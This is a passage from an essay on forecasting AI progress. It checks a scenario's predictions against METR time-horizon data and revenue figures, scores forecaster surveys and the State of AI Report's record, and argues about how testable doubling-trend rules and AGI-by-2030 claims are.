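- **Research speed.** The scenario had AI speeding up AI software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's capability scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts this several months ahead of the scenario. But the two figures measure different things, since METR credited AI with only part of the speed-up.
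- **Time horizon.** A central version of the group's model had AI completing tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, 80 percent of the time. The benchmark-based estimate that Naam compares with OpenAI's data is about nine hours. A chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. Both convert index scores into hours, and both are far short.
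- **Revenue.** The leading company was to reach $55 billion a year, nearly three times OpenAI's figure for 2025.

A survey of many forecasters is better evidence about their mistakes than a list of famous failures, because it includes everyone who answered, right or wrong. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest reviewed a forecasting survey for 2025. Respondents expected the best model to score 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but it scored 81 percent. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

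The longest public record comes from the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field that ends with predictions for the next twelve months. Of 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That many misses show that the predictions could fail. The 48 percent hit rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were, since someone who predicted only that chips would get faster would do better.

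The sceptical forecast that there will be no artificial general intelligence on 1 January 2030 has a date but no measure that would settle it. Its author put forward ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy and on which the models of early 2025 scored close to zero. In his view, a high score within a few years would show some progress towards general intelligence, and continued failure would show slow progress. He also said that no score, even 100 percent, would show that a system had general intelligence, so a high score could count against the forecast but couldn't refute it. In the discussion that followed, he came closer to a test when he wrote that a much better sign would be AI replacing human labour in several kinds of job for which nobody can write step-by-step instructions. If he named the jobs and the share of the work that AI would have to take over, the forecast would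 be as testable as Cotra's first one.

### The case for rough trends

People who use trends for planning may object that this approach throws away useful knowledge. A company deciding whether to build a data centre needs some estimate of demand in three years, and "AI is improving several-fold a year" is better than nothing. A strict rule also fails too easily. Growth turned out to be faster than one doubling every seven months, and someone who dropped the trend for that reason would have been worse off than someone who kept a loose version of it.

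Farmer and Lafond's results support much of this. They made useful cost forecasts for dozens of products by extending a straight line based on five yearly changes, without using any knowledge of why costs were falling. Their method also shows that a rough trend can be stated precisely, with error bands as wide as the record requires.

A looser doubling rule takes longer to fail. Suppose someone claims only that METR's time horizon will at least double every year, which is far slower than any recent rate. The claim leaves plenty of room for error and is probably useful for planning. But if the horizon stopped growing, with the same measurement errors as in the stall calculation, the claim would fail half the time after 17 months and almost always after 34. The 131-day rule would reach those failure rates after six and twelve months. Anyone can choose the safer claim, as long as they don't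 present its survival as support for the faster one.

A failed rule can also remain the best available guide for a while. If a reading is too high for the 196-day rule, a sensible planner switches to a faster rate with a wider band and keeps extrapolating. In the same discussion, the sceptic who wrote about 2030 made the related point that someone who eats one sandwich on Monday and two on Tuesday is increasing consumption far faster than Moore's law, but what matters is whether the growth continues. A rough trend is more useful when it has already lasted through many doublings than when it rests on the latest two or three readings.
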